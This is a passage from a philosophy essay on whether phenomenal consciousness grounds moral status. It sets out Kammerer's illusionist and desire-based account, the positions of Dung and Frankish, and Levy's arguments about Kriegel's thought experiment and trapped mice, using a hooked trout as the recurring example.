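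In his third reply, Kammerer says that Dung defends only the claim that phenomenal consciousness sometimes contributes to value. Kammerer's target is the stronger claim that phenomenal states matter much more than similar non-phenomenal states. He compares this to the difference between saying that men have rights and saying that they have special rights that women lack. If introspection supports the stronger claim, it must represent felt pain as having a value that sets it apart from everything else. Kammerer says that this resembles the judgements introspection gets wrong, which also present experience as extraordinary. He admits that Dung could still dispute whether the judgement belongs with the mistaken ones, and that it is unclear how much justification is lost.

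Kammerer is more convincing on the stronger claim. If introspection is wrong about pain's nature and about how directly people know it, it is poor evidence that pain has a unique kind of value. But this does little to weaken Frankish's view, which does not rely on direct acquaintance with pain's badness. He thinks that people in pain reliably judge that they are in a bad state because the state really does seize their attention and make them desperate for relief. Kammerer can still ask how we know that being in such a state is bad. Frankish has no special answer to this, but perhaps no one who has to justify a basic moral belief has one.

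### What desire can replace

Kammerer suggests, as one option among several, basing the value of mental states on desire. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because, at least normally, the animal wants it to stop. He thinks desire can be defined by what desires do, so researchers can investigate what an animal wants without settling whether it is conscious. The animal welfare scientist Marian Dawkins recommends this approach for as long as consciousness remains poorly understood, but Kammerer thinks it should be permanent. He does not want desire to replace consciousness as a simple test of moral status. Some theorists attribute very simple likes and dislikes to bacteria, while people can care about something and also want to go on caring about it. Kammerer expects the more sophisticated desires to matter more.

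These positions lead to different questions about the trout:

| Position | Question about the hooked trout | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Radical realism | Does being hooked feel like anything to it? | By inference from its brain and behaviour, which can only be clues |
| Dung and Frankish | Is it in states like those that people mistake for felt pain, and to what extent? | By studying its attention, motivation and other reactions |
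| Kammerer | What does it want, and how sophisticated is the desire? | By studying what it tries to get or avoid |

Researchers guided by the last two positions would do much the same work but might weigh the results differently. Suppose the trout struggles against the hook while information about the injury stays in one part of its brain. This might be like the unconscious pain signals that can occur in people under anaesthetic, which hardly anyone worries about, so someone who followed Dung might give the trout's state little weight. Someone who followed Kammerer would instead ask whether the trout wants to get free, and a frustrated desire might matter even if it is not conscious.

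Kammerer's earlier paper creates a problem for this approach. In 2019 he suspected, as part of his case against the conservatives, that people who agree that pain is bad because we want it to stop are tacitly thinking of a *felt* wanting. If he was right, an unfelt desire may not seem so important, and his argument about introspection threatens the new basis of ethics along with the old one. By 2022 he had answered that the concept of desire must have no phenomenal component, and that any reasons for valuing desires in this sense would survive. He did not say how strong those reasons are.

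Kammerer accepts that we would lose something by dropping sentience as the basis of animal ethics. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who also thinks consciousness is too indeterminate to be that basis, says people can go on caring about animals for whatever reasons they already have. Kammerer replies that one of those reasons was their confidence that their own pains are bad because of how they feel. He suspects that people once saw value in things themselves, as when a cold drink looked good to someone thirsty, and moved it into their experiences when they began to doubt that the outside world contains value. He thinks materialism now gives us reason to doubt that experiences contain value either.

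### Levy's mice

In *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, Neil Levy (2024) argues for a weaker link between phenomenal consciousness and moral status without assuming illusionism, which he finds appealing but not wholly convincing. He discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, in which God offers to let you achieve everything you want if you give up phenomenal consciousness, though you will think and act as before. Kriegel sees no difference, for his own sake, between accepting this and being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suspects that this reaction is peculiar to certain times and places. He suggests that the Greeks of Homer's age, who prized glory very highly, might have taken the offer for their own benefit.

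Kriegel and others think that phenomenal consciousness makes it wrong to sacrifice a being's welfare for a greater benefit to others. Levy objects that mice are almost certainly conscious, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong to trap a few of them to protect grain that many people need. Saying that humans have richer experiences would not answer this objection, because other animals may have even richer ones. A mantis shrimp, for example, has between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell for seeing colour, whereas people have three.

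The objection shows at most that phenomenal consciousness is not enough for this special protection. Someone could accept this and still think that consciousness is necessary for moral status and that the ability to reason and plan adds to that status. An animal rights advocate might also deny that trapping the mice is acceptable.

Levy's other argument more directly addresses whether consciousness is necessary for moral value. He says that philosophers' reasons for thinking it important apply equally well to access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. Kriegel, for example, appeals to the privacy of experience, but Levy answers that his own thoughts about giraffes are as private as his experience of red. The philosopher Gwen Bradford describes a prisoner who wants his children to flourish and would be much better off if he were aware that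 they do. Levy replies that this compares having information with lacking it, so it does not show that felt awareness is better than awareness with no feel. He concludes that phenomenal consciousness may be enough to give a being moral value but may not be necessary, and may add relatively little to how much the being matters overall.

This leaves room for moral status even if illusionism is true. But Levy makes an exception for pain. He says his own experiences seem rather faint apart from pain, which seems bad to him at least in large part because of how it seems. On his view, the trout's mental abilities might largely determine how much its life matters compared with a person's, but whether it is wrong to leave the trout on the hook could still depend on whether being hooked feels like anything to it.
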